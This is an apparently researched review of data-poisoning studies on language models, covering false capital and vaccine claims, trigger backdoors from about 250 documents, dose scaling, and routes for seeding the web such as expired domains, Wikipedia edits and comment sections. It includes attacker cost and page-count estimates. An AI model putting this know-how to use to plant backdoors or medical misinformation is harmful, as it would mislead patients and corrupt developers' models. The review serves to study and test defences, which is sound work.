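A tester who knew which fact an attacker had changed could ask the model about it. In their main experiment, Tian and Rizoiu checked whether that would be enough, because people also use models to make decisions that depend only partly on the fact. They trained eight models on sentences that gave countries the wrong capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and trained matched controls on the true versions. They then had each model supply the information for a simple guessing game.

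The game's board has eight city cards, including the true capital and the false one. A program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each naming four of the cards and asking whether the country's capital is among them. Each card has its own pattern of seven correct answers, and the program picks the card whose pattern is closest to the model's answers. This rule never changes, so the pick can change only if the answers do. Any two patterns differ in four places, so one wrong answer can't change the result. The false capital normally beats the true one only if at least three of the four answers that distinguish them match its pattern, though two can be enough in a tie.

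With 1,000 false sentences per country, the models gave the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases when asked directly. The results in the game were very different, as four of the eight models show.

| Model | False capital on direct questions | False capital in the game, control → poisoned | Right card in the game, control → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
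| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

Across all eight, the false capital's share of picks rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 points over the controls. The game is designed to correct single errors, but that explains only part of this resistance. The poisoned Qwen2.5-0.5B named the false capital every time it was asked directly, but even on a single question that separated the two capitals, it favoured the false side only 42% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for clean models.

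The last column of the table is worrying. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, while its picks of the false capital rose by only 10.3. In the remaining errors, it chose other cities. When some of the seven answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the closest overall match may be Rome. A false fact can therefore cause mistakes that look unrelated to it, and a tester who searched only for the planted answer would miss most of Gemma's decline.

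A correct direct answer didn't guarantee a correct decision either. With 500 false sentences per country, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so those 15 facts passed the direct test. But the same facts accounted for 12 of the 18 boards on which the larger model's pick moved from the true capital to the false one, and 26 of 63 in the smaller model. Two clean models differed in this way on only one to three boards. The poison had weakened the preference for the true capital without reversing it. In the smallest model, that preference fell on these passing facts from overwhelming to about 1.2 to 1 per token, and right-or-wrong scoring misses this change.

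Retraining on the truth could also correct a model's answers without correcting its decisions. In one version of the experiment, false sentences had replaced all the true ones. After correction, a Qwen model preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons but picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A clean model given the same correction picked the right card 88.4% of the time. In another version, the true sentences had stayed in the training text beside the false ones. The corrected model then picked the right card 82.7% of the time and was not consistently worse than clean models. The 2025 attack left most of the Pile's accurate medical text in place, so the milder result is probably the better guide.

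These experiments used far more poison than the medical one. In the two smallest models, false sentences made up about 35% of the training tokens at the higher dose, compared with 0.001% in the vaccine run. Capitals are also simpler than medicine, since a country has one capital but a drug can be right for one patient and dangerous for another. The percentages therefore can't be applied to medicine, but the warning about testing still holds. A tester can't infer how a model will act on a fact from whether it states that fact correctly.

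### What a better test needs

A test for planted medical claims has to cover the topics an attacker might have chosen. The 2025 team knew its 60 topics, but a developer who suspects nothing would have to guess which falsehoods could do the most damage, such as those about vaccines, insulin, blood thinners or doses for children. Direct questions are a good start, since they exposed the false capitals almost every time, but the test should also have the model use each fact in a larger task, such as writing a treatment plan or a discharge letter.

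Tests should have the model write free-form answers to several wordings of each request, because wording can make a large difference. Llama-3.1-8B gave 6 of the 12 false capitals when prompted for a city and 11 when prompted for one factual sentence.

Graders need to check for the meaning of the false claim, not its exact words. Of the 15 bushfire answers that claimed there were arson arrests, only seven gave the planted figure of 183. Others said police had arrested 13 or 133 people. In a follow-up, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately. Posts with the correct number, 24, but the false wording "arrests for arson" produced the false arrest claim in 58% of answers, while posts with the wrong number but the correct legal wording never did. Similarly, a medical test that checked only for a false dose would miss the false idea that the drug is safe.

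A better test also needs matched controls, which are the hardest part to get in practice. A research team can train a second small model on clean text, but a company is unlikely to train a commercial model twice just for comparison. Without a control, testers can still find errors by checking the model's answers against good medical evidence, but they can't tell whether those errors came from poisoned data, honest mistakes on the web or too little training.

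Judging harm requires clinicians, preferably ones who don't know which model wrote each passage. According to Tian and Rizoiu, the 2025 study did use blinded clinical review of the generated passages. This reduces concern about biased marking and is a good reason to trust the harm result over the benchmark result. Reviewers also need narrow questions. Tian and Rizoiu's two annotators agreed on all 240 answers about whether the text asserted arson arrests, but on only 52.5% about whether it was a proper response to the prompt. Clinicians should likewise agree more often on "Does this tell the patient to stop a needed drug?" than on "Is this harmful?"

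Such a test would also have to be fairly large. If a clean model gives harmful answers 10% of the time and poisoning raises that to 14.8%, a standard calculation shows that an 80% chance of detecting the rise requires about 740 answers per model. Twelve prompts on each of 60 topics would produce 720, which is nearly enough. Clinicians would have a lot to read, but not an unreasonable amount.

### Dynamic red-teaming and open-ended safety tests

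Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. In dynamic red-teaming, a program writes new prompts during the test and adapts them to the model's replies, so a developer can't train a model on the questions in advance. Pan, Jian and colleagues built such a system for medicine and ran it on 15 models, adding a sixteenth for MedQA (*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, 2025).

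The researchers first asked ordinary MedQA questions, on which the median score was 86%. Telling the models that more than one option could be correct lowered the median to 80% and lowered three models' scores by over 35 points each. The researchers then took 100 questions that each model had answered correctly and had an attacking program alter them over up to five rounds. The program could change a question to ask which treatment is *not* suitable, or add plausible wrong options, irrelevant narrative, a misleading hint or a physically impossible measurement. On average, the models eventually got 94% of these questions wrong. The most robust model, OpenAI's o4-mini, got 69% wrong.

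Written answers were hardly more robust. The study used 192 cases from HealthBench, an open-ended test for which physicians listed things a good answer must do or avoid. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored only 42% before any attack. The attacking program then targeted criteria that the answers had met, and succeeded about 76% of the time across the six best models. GPT-4o did well on MedQA and much worse on HealthBench, while MedGemma moved up in the rankings, which suggests that an exam score is a poor guide even to which of two models is better.

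The 94% doesn't estimate how often these models mislead patients, because the program had five attempts per question to cause an error. No doctors were tested the same way for comparison. The team's test for false statements, in which an automatic detector found errors in about 74% of answers, calls for similar caution. The researchers had picked the 131 prompts because older GPT models failed on all of them, and the detector was right only 82% of the time when checked on known cases.

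As a test for poisoning, this kind of attack has a ceiling that mirrors the floor in MedQA. If a clean model fails on 94 of 100 questions, a poisoned version can fail on at most six more. A milder attack would leave more room for a difference to appear. Pan and colleagues also did not compare poisoned models with clean ones. Their results are good evidence that a model with a high MedQA score can still be unreliable, but they don't show that red-teaming would have detected the poisoned models in the 2025 study.

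Some recent safety tests come closer to ordinary use. *MedRiskEval* (2025) tests models from the viewpoints of a clinician, a patient and a general user, and includes a category for health misinformation. Its example prompts are questions people ask, such as whether to stop taking insulin when blood sugar is low or whether vaccines cause autism. These prompts might well expose a model poisoned on vaccines, but probably not one poisoned on an obscure neurosurgical procedure.

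*CLINIC* (2025) tests healthcare models in several languages. Its safety measures include the share of harmful prompts that a model resists and toxicity, which it defines as rude or offensive language. Neither is designed to catch trigger-free misinformation. A harmless prompt can bring out a planted claim, so the model has nothing to refuse, and a false answer in the calm tone of a medical textbook would not count as toxic.

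## How much false text does it take?

You can measure false text by its share of the training tokens or by the number of false documents. The two rise together within a single training run, but which one matters affects how many false articles it takes to corrupt a larger model. For a model trained on twenty times as much text, an attacker needs twenty times as many articles if the share matters, but no more than for the smaller model if the number does.

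### The estimate for LLaMA 2

Alber and colleagues used the share of false text in the training data to estimate what an attack on a commercial-sized model would take. Their 2,000 false vaccine articles made up 0.001% of 100 billion training tokens. The same share of LLaMA 2's two trillion tokens is 20 million tokens, or 40,000 articles of the same length. TechSpot quotes the researchers as saying these would cost under US$100 to generate, which fits the $5 they paid for 2,000.

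The estimate assumes that the same share of false text does similar harm in a much larger model. The largest LLaMA 2 has 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). If the harm depends on the number of false articles rather than their share, 2,000 articles costing $5 would be enough.

Writing the articles is easy either way, but getting 40,000 of them into the corpus is much harder than getting 2,000 in. This difference grows with the corpus. For a corpus of 20 trillion tokens, an attacker would need 400,000 articles if the share of false text is what matters, but still only 2,000 if it is the number of false articles.

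### 250 documents at every model size

The best evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters comes from research on backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They tested each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

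A poisoned document began with ordinary text from The Pile, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average penalty per token. A perplexity of 50 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. They had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the backdoor as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

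The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The share fell more than 20-fold with no clear loss of effect. The largest model's share was about a sixth of the share in the medical team's vaccine run.

A larger model also learns more from each example, which could have offset the dilution by clean text. The backdoor worked about equally well with half and double the usual amount of clean text at the same model size, which helps to rule this out.

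In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and a trigger that made it switch from English to German. They resumed its training from the halfway point and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on, almost regardless of the share.

The number of poisoned examples needed depended partly on how they were spread through training. Training programs process examples in batches and adjust the model once per batch. When the researchers put more poisoned examples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total, perhaps because learning the backdoor takes a certain number of separate adjustments. In another test, they poisoned whole batches at three points in training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the 143,000 batches. Pythia learned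 the backdoor in about four batches each time, however much clean text it had already seen, but with 1,024 examples per batch, that meant about 4,000 poisoned examples. The figure of 250 evidently depends on the behaviour and on how the examples are arranged.

Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. The backdoors had all worked nearly every time at first, but they faded at different rates, and the team could not say why from only three cases. Poisoning Pythia lowered its scores on eight standard tests by at most one percentage point.

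### Why a false claim may behave differently

If a trigger phrase appears only in the poisoned documents, gibberish always follows it, whether the corpus holds 6 billion tokens or 260 billion. Adding clean text lowers the poison's share of the corpus, but the poison still makes up 100% of the text after the trigger. The attacker needs only enough examples for the model to learn the pattern, so you would expect that number to stay constant as the corpus grows.

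A false claim about vaccines competes with many true ones, and a larger corpus normally contains more true ones. An average topic in the 2025 study would have about 90,000 references in 100 billion tokens of The Pile, by the earlier rough estimate from the study's totals. If LLaMA 2's training text mentioned the topic at the same rate, it would contain about 1.8 million references.

| Training tokens | False articles | Estimated ordinary references to the topic | False share of text on the topic |
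|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 2,000 | 90,000 | 2.2% |
| 2 trillion | 2,000 | 1.8 million | 0.1% |
| 2 trillion | 40,000 | 1.8 million | 2.2% |

On this view, the effect of added text depends on its share of all the text relevant to the same prediction. The medical team was therefore right to scale up the number of articles, and Souly and colleagues were right that backdoors need no scaling. A falsehood about a subject with almost no other text, such as an invented disease, should also behave more like a backdoor than a falsehood about vaccines does.

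Souly and colleagues tested a few narrow backdoors and leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data. Their appendix lists belief manipulation among the attacks that do more than make a model's output collapse, but they did not test it.

Some evidence suggests that competition between true and false claims matters. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a model was more likely to recall a fact correctly if it appeared more often in the pretraining text, a pattern that emerged early in training. This supports the idea that abundant true text helps a model retain a fact, but the study didn't involve deliberate falsehoods. Earlier work reviewed in *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) suggests that when claims conflict, models favour those that appear more often or come from sources that look trustworthy.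 False articles written like good medical prose could therefore have more influence than we would expect from their number alone.

Agreement among the false articles may matter too. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) gives an example. Suppose half the answers in a corpus are correct and the other half are split equally among N different errors. A model that matches these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.5/N. With five errors, each gets 0.1, so the correct answer is five times as likely as any one of them. If all the false text repeats one error, that error is as likely as the correct answer. Ordinary mistakes on the web often differ from one another, but a deliberate campaign can repeat the same false claim.

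### Vaccine brands and other preferences

The Pfizer and Moderna experiment by Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues is a better comparison for medical misinformation, because it used no trigger phrase and put the false text into pretraining. They trained models of five sizes on about 40 tokens per parameter and tested three proportions of poisoned text. Those figures give the number of poisoned tokens each model was trained on, and the table lists nine of the fifteen poisoned models in order of that number. The last column is the rise in the model's preference for the promoted name compared with a clean model of the same size, averaged over the vaccine, car and aircraft brands.

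| Poisoned tokens (approx.) | Model size | Share of training tokens | Rise in preference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | 16.0 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 |
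| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 |
| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 |

The number of poisoned tokens predicts the results much better than their share of the corpus does. Among the three models with a 0.001% share, the rise went from 3.0 points in the smallest to 11.2 in the largest. Two models with around 270,000 poisoned tokens rose by 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the larger one trained on eleven times as much text. Above two or three million poisoned tokens, adding more made little difference.

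This is a problem for the view that true text on the same subject dilutes false text, since the larger corpora presumably mentioned these brands more often too. The experiment doesn't refute that view, though, because Graf's team, unlike Souly and colleagues, did not vary the amount of text for a model of fixed size. The larger models' greater ability to learn may therefore have hidden the dilution. One pair of results in the table may be a sign of this, since the largest model moved less with 520,000 poisoned tokens than a much smaller one did with 600,000.

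The claims also had little direct opposition. Many web pages mention both vaccine makers, but few argue that Moderna is better on the particular points in the poisoned passages. By contrast, thousands of pages exist specifically to rebut the claim that vaccines cause autism.

The format of the false text may also have strengthened its effect. The table's results come from passages laid out as conversations between a user and an assistant, and the researchers tested each untuned model in the same format as its poisoned text. This layout is rare in ordinary web text, so it could have acted as a weak trigger. Removing the user and assistant labels made little difference to the untuned models at a poisoned share of 0.1%, but the effect had already levelled off at that share. The preferences also shrank after instruction tuning.

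### Overall damage to a model

A different reason to measure the share is to predict how much poison lowers a model's quality in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained poisoned and clean models of the same design on the same number of tokens, then compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

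Δ ≈ C εᵃ

Here ε is the poisoned share and C is a constant for a given model and length of training. The exponent *a* determines how quickly the damage falls as ε shrinks. Cutting ε from 1% to 0.001% divides the damage by a million if *a* is 2, by a thousand if it is 1, and by about 32 if it is ½.

In the models Halder and colleagues trained, the exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. A simple argument predicts an exponent of 2. A fully trained model is at a minimum of the penalty, so moving it a small distance raises the penalty in proportion to the square of that distance. Poison moves the model a distance proportional to ε, so the penalty should rise with ε². Halder and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the training objective depends smoothly on the poison and the clean model is at a well-defined optimum.

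Their explanation is that a model learns a lot from rare examples. Limiting the influence of extreme examples during training protects the model from poison but also loses some of this information. In a simplified mathematical model that they could solve exactly, the best trade-off gives an exponent of q/(q + 2) when the amount of data grows in step with the number of parameters, and 2 − 2/q when data is far more plentiful, where q is larger when extreme examples are rarer. If q is 4, the exponents are 0.67 and 1.5, which lead to very different forecasts.

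This makes it risky to extrapolate from high doses to 0.001%, but it doesn't show whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters. Each comparison kept the training length fixed, so both rose together. The researchers also used random poison and measured general quality, which false articles on a single topic might barely change.

### Repeated false facts in a small update

In continual pretraining, false claims can make up a far larger share of the text. In *Layer of Truth* (2026, first released in 2025), Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on pairs of true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. For the name of the inability to sleep, for example, the true answer was "insomnia" and the false one was "narcolepsy". They wrote each answer into text in several styles, including encyclopedia entries, news and forum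 posts, and varied the fraction of the text that used the false answer.

They define a belief as the difference between the log-probabilities a model assigns to the two answers:

ΔLL = log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

If the model gives "insomnia" a probability of 0.6 and "narcolepsy" 0.2, the difference between their log probabilities is log 3, or about 1.1, and the model counts as holding the true belief. If the probabilities are swapped, the difference is −1.1. A larger absolute value means a stronger preference. The team also sorted written answers into correct, false and ambiguous.

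| False share of the update | Rate of false preferences across the models |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Above 55%, with a peak of about 64% |

According to the abstract, "moderate poisoning (50–100%)" flips over 55% of responses, but the results support this only at poisoning levels of 90% and above. At 50% poisoning, the rate was about half that.

These rates seem to come from the written answers, because Churina and colleagues report them alongside the share of answers that were ambiguous, about 25% to 35%. If 30% of answers were ambiguous at every dose, about 10% of the clear answers were false at the lowest dose and 43% at the middle one. Those figures are close to the share of the text that was false, much as one would expect from the antibiotics example.

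The timing also suggests that competing text matters. At the listed settings, 12,000 training steps of four passages each give about 920 passages for each of the 52 facts. When 10% of the text was false, that meant around 90 false passages and 830 true ones per fact. When all the text was false, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 steps, or some 80 false passages per fact. Similar numbers of false passages therefore seem to have had a noticeable effect on their own but little effect when true passages outnumbered them nine to one. The comparison is rough because the two models had completed different amounts of training and the researchers don't define a "visible" shift.

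These percentages aren't comparable to the 0.001% in the 2025 medical study. The update contained only the tested facts, at most about 12 million tokens, while the medical team mixed its false articles into a general corpus. The closest equivalent in the vaccine run is the estimated 2% of text on the topic that was false, which is below the lowest percentage Churina's team tried.

Heavy repetition also did damage that a tester would notice. Every poisoned condition lowered scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by much more than extra training on clean text did. When the researchers asked models late in training to justify a false answer, the explanations broke down into repeated phrases and fragments.

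### Plausible claims need less text

The amount of false text needed must also depend on what the text claims. Slocum and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 invented documents for each false fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Plausible inventions, such as a false account of a recent event, took hold readily, and the model's answers supported them even when challenged. Claims that contradicted basic science, such as a new law of gravity, were much more fragile. A slightly wrong drug dose would probably take hold more easily than the claim that insulin is a poison.

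Other researchers have used similar amounts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes training on 40,000 documents per topic, each about 500 tokens long. One topic was false information about the US approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. The LLaMA 2 estimate is also 40,000 articles, but these documents were used in a short period of later training. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) generated 10,000 documents for each fact they taught directly to an 8-billion-parameter model. These researchers wanted strong beliefs to study, so they used amounts that work, but far smaller amounts may also work.

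### An experiment that would decide it

To separate the explanations, a team would have to vary the false articles, the true text on the same topic and the rest of the corpus independently. They could first train a model on 100 billion tokens that include 2,000 false vaccine articles, then train models of the same size on 400 billion tokens that include the same 2,000 articles. The added text would mention vaccines as often as the original text in one version of the larger corpus, and not at all in the other.

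| What decides the harm | Added text with vaccine references | Added text without them |
|---|---|---|
| Number of false articles | Harm stays the same | Harm stays the same |
| False share of the whole corpus | Harm falls | Harm falls |
| False share of text on vaccines | Harm falls | Harm stays the same |

Each poisoned model would need its own matched control, trained on 2,000 accurate articles. The team should then repeat the experiment with a larger model, and with an obscure topic where almost nothing else in the training data contradicts the false articles.

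Small research models would be affordable, since Souly and colleagues completed 72 training runs. Measuring the harm would be harder. If the original dose raised the rate of harmful answers from 10% to 14.8% and the added text halved that increase, an 80% chance of detecting the remaining 2.4-point increase would take about 2,700 judged answers per model. Distinguishing the halved increase from the full one would take at least as many, and training several models at each dose would multiply the work.

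## Would false text planted on the web reach a finished model?

Alber and colleagues put their false articles directly into the training corpus. An outsider would have to publish the text on the web, and several steps could then keep it from affecting the finished model. The crawler may never collect the page. The program that turns the page into plain text may drop the false passage, or the developer's filters may reject the whole page. Even if the text gets into the corpus, later training may undo its effect. Researchers have measured most of these steps separately, using saved web pages and fairly small models.

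### Altering public datasets

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that outsiders could have changed ten public image datasets. Each dataset was a list of web addresses, and users had to download the images themselves. If a site's owner lets the domain name lapse, a stranger can buy it and serve different images to the next person who downloads the dataset. For US$60 a year, the team could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M.

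The researchers bought a few expired domains to see whether people still downloaded these datasets. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have altered, but they served no images. They also checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used the attack, and found none. The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where curators have left out standard integrity checks. Carlini and colleagues replied that curators had left them out of every large dataset of the previous decade.

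Text corpora often reach developers as finished copies, so buying a domain afterwards doesn't change them. The team studied Wikipedia, which regularly publishes a full copy of its articles. Editors revert most vandalism quickly, but false text copied before it is reverted stays in that copy permanently. From records of past edits, the team estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English articles this way. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The team did not edit any articles, and it expects bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

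The effect on a corpus depends on how much of it comes from Wikipedia. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* puts Wikipedia at 4.3% of the first Dolma corpus, so 6.5% of that would be a little under 0.3% of the text. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so the same calculation gives about 0.004%. That is still above the 0.001% in the vaccine run, though the first figure is a share of documents and the second is a share of tokens. But the calculation assumes an attempt on every Wikipedia article, and few articles deal with any one medical subject.

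### The odds for a comment

Graf and colleagues studied comment sections as a way to plant text on the rest of the web, because visitors can add comments to pages they don't own. To avoid posting anything on real sites, they took pages that Common Crawl had already saved, replaced the existing comments with short planted passages, and ran the pages through the published software that prepared Dolma 3.

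| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment remains after conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes basic rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

Each percentage applies to the pages that passed the previous step. The three filters together let through 5.5%, so the overall chance is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) Filtering is by far the biggest obstacle once a comment is in place.

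The filters accept or reject whole pages, and a comment is usually a small part of its page. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, and the team found no significant effect from replacing those comments with planted ones. Rewording the planted comments over several rounds didn't significantly raise the pass rate either. Developers therefore can't rely on these filters to pick out false comments, though attackers gain little by rewording them.

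Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. To test the effect, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, paraphrase pages that contained planted text. Strings of random characters, like those used to teach a model to write gibberish, remained in only 1.2% of the pages, while claims that one product was better than another remained in 65.3%. Rewriting would therefore stop some backdoors, but most medical misinformation would probably remain, since a false claim about a drug is ordinary English. With this step added, the overall odds for a comment fall only to about 0.09%.

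Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's entire share of Dolma 3. But Wikipedia's share is an actual amount, whereas 0.13% is the most that someone could plant by trying to post a comment on every page in the crawl.

### What a campaign would take

At these odds, an attacker who wanted 2,000 false documents in the corpus, the number used in the vaccine run, would have to try about 1.5 million pages. Planting the 40,000 documents in the LLaMA 2 estimate would take about 30 million pages, and planting the 250 that were enough for a backdoor would take about 190,000. The researchers consider up to a million pages feasible with automated posting.

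Planting medical misinformation through comments takes more documents than a count of false articles suggests, because comments are much shorter. The test comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while each false vaccine article had 500 tokens, so it would take about ten comments to match the false text in one article.

| Target | Comments in the corpus | Pages to try |
|---|---|---|
| As many documents as the vaccine run | 2,000 | 1.5 million |
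| As much false text as the vaccine run | 20,000 | 15 million |
| As many documents as the LLaMA 2 estimate | 40,000 | 30 million |
| As much false text as the LLaMA 2 estimate | 400,000 | 300 million |

The largest figure is about one in seven pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl. Longer comments would reduce the number of pages, but Graf and colleagues measured the odds only for short comments.

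Most of the pages in the last column have no comment section, so an attacker would have to post far fewer comments than there are pages. A posted comment's chance of reaching the corpus is 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 4%. An attacker would therefore have to post about 51,000 comments to get 2,000 documents into the corpus, and about ten million to reach the largest target.

An attacker's real odds could easily be lower than 0.13%. In a larger count in the paper, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment software (23%) had a form that accepted posts without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, every number in the last column would be more than four times as high. The estimate also leaves out moderators and spam filters. Because it starts from pages already in the archive, it ignores the chance that the crawler doesn't return after the comment appears.

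Some attackers could also have better odds than the average. Graf and colleagues think languages with little text on the web are easier to saturate with false text, and that developers who publish their data sources give attackers useful information. They used one public set of filters, and a company's private crawler and filters may produce quite different odds.

### Advertisements and an attacker's own pages

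Graf and colleagues also tested whether text could reach Common Crawl through paid advertisements on other people's pages. They found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages. About 93% of the slots were empty, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves pages without running it. When the team opened 10,000 pages in a browser, about three-quarters of the slots held advertisements in separate frames, whose wording doesn't become part of the page's own text. The few slots with readable text contained none from an advertiser.

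The odds are different for someone who publishes false articles on their own website. They don't need a comment section, so the 3.4% doesn't apply, and the false text is the main content of the page, which conversion to plain text is meant to keep. But a crawler has to find a new site that few others link to, and the filters will assess the false article itself instead of a respectable page with a bad comment at the bottom. None of these studies measured the odds for this route, and neither 0.13% nor 4% is a good estimate of them.

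The closest thing to a real trial is bixonimania, an eye condition invented by Almira Osmanovic Thunström. She describes her plan in a Scientific American interview, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She planted mentions of the condition in places that Common Crawl might collect, but she did not attempt a mass campaign and expected the mentions to be too few to have any effect. When she described only the symptoms, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned blue light.

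This case shows that publishing a false medical paper is easy, since the preprint server took down the two reports only later. It is weak evidence about whether false text gets through crawling and filtering. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the reports reached the chatbots through Common Crawl, but the chatbots may have used web search, and she didn't report repeating the questions with search off. Doing so with a new model would no longer be a clean test, because the condition now has a Wikipedia page and wide press coverage that calls it a hoax.

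### What remains after instruction tuning

False text that reaches the corpus still has to affect the model that people use. Graf and colleagues ran an experiment on three pairs of brands, one of which was the vaccine makers Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short passages, planted 40 and kept 20 for testing. After pretraining, they instruction-tuned every model on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour.

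Clean models preferred the promoted brand in 51% to 57% of tests. The table gives the rise over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, averaged over the three pairs.

| Model size | 0.001% planted, untuned | 0.001% planted, tuned | 0.1% planted, untuned | 0.1% planted, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
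| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a 0.001% share of planted text raised the preference by 11.2 points before tuning but only 2.3 after it. With 100 times as much planted text, a 0.1% share, the rise was 19.0 points before tuning and 2.6 after. Smaller models kept more of the effect. At the 0.1% share, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

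The remaining 2 or 3 points in the large models may be chance, because a real effect should not shrink when the share of false text increases tenfold. In the 709-million-parameter model, the rise after tuning was 1.5 points at a share of 0.001%, 2.7 at 0.01% and 0.9 at 0.1%.

Those results come from passages formatted as conversations. Plain passages are closer to normal web text and to the articles in the 2025 study. At a 0.1% share, they had no visible effect on the largest model after tuning (−0.3 points).

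This is encouraging, but the result only concerns brand preferences. The published figures average vaccine makers with car and aircraft manufacturers, so the vaccine preference alone could have faded more or less than the average. A mild preference between two good vaccines is also very different from a belief that vaccines are dangerous.

### Why the studies disagree

TechSpot reported that instruction tuning did not repair the poisoned medical models, and *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* also describes planted claims that outlasted later training. For that paper, Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them planted. The planted text gave the false answer to 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Everest, and favored an arbitrary product in 50 product comparisons.

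The models then went through instruction tuning and further training on pairs of better and worse replies. They still favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did, for both facts and products. When the team asked the largest model whether Texas is bigger than California, its reply was no, with a false area for each state. The paper's smaller figure, persistence at 0.001%, comes from a different attack, in which a trigger made the model produce gibberish. The team tested the planted answers only at 0.1%.

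A larger dose doesn't explain why these beliefs lasted when the brand preferences in Graf's study mostly faded. Judging by the paper's count of trained models, each belief model seems to have trained on all 100 comparisons together. If so, each comparison had about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the text. Graf's largest model trained on as many as 52 million tokens about a single pair of brands but still lost most of the effect.

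The subject matter doesn't explain it either, at least for products, because Graf and colleagues took their three brand pairs from the earlier study. Model size is no better an explanation, because the findings conflict. Graf's larger models kept less of the planted preference, while Zhang and colleagues saw no clear pattern with size in planted beliefs. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a planted backdoor behaviour lasted through clean later training and grew stronger in larger models.

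That leaves the later training as the most likely cause. The two teams tuned their models on different collections of conversations, and a collection with more examples, or with more even-handed comparisons, would push a preference further back towards 50%. This is only a guess, because neither team varied the tuning data while keeping everything else the same. Pretraining also differed, with Zhang's 604-million-parameter model trained on about 166 tokens per parameter and all of Graf's models on about 40.

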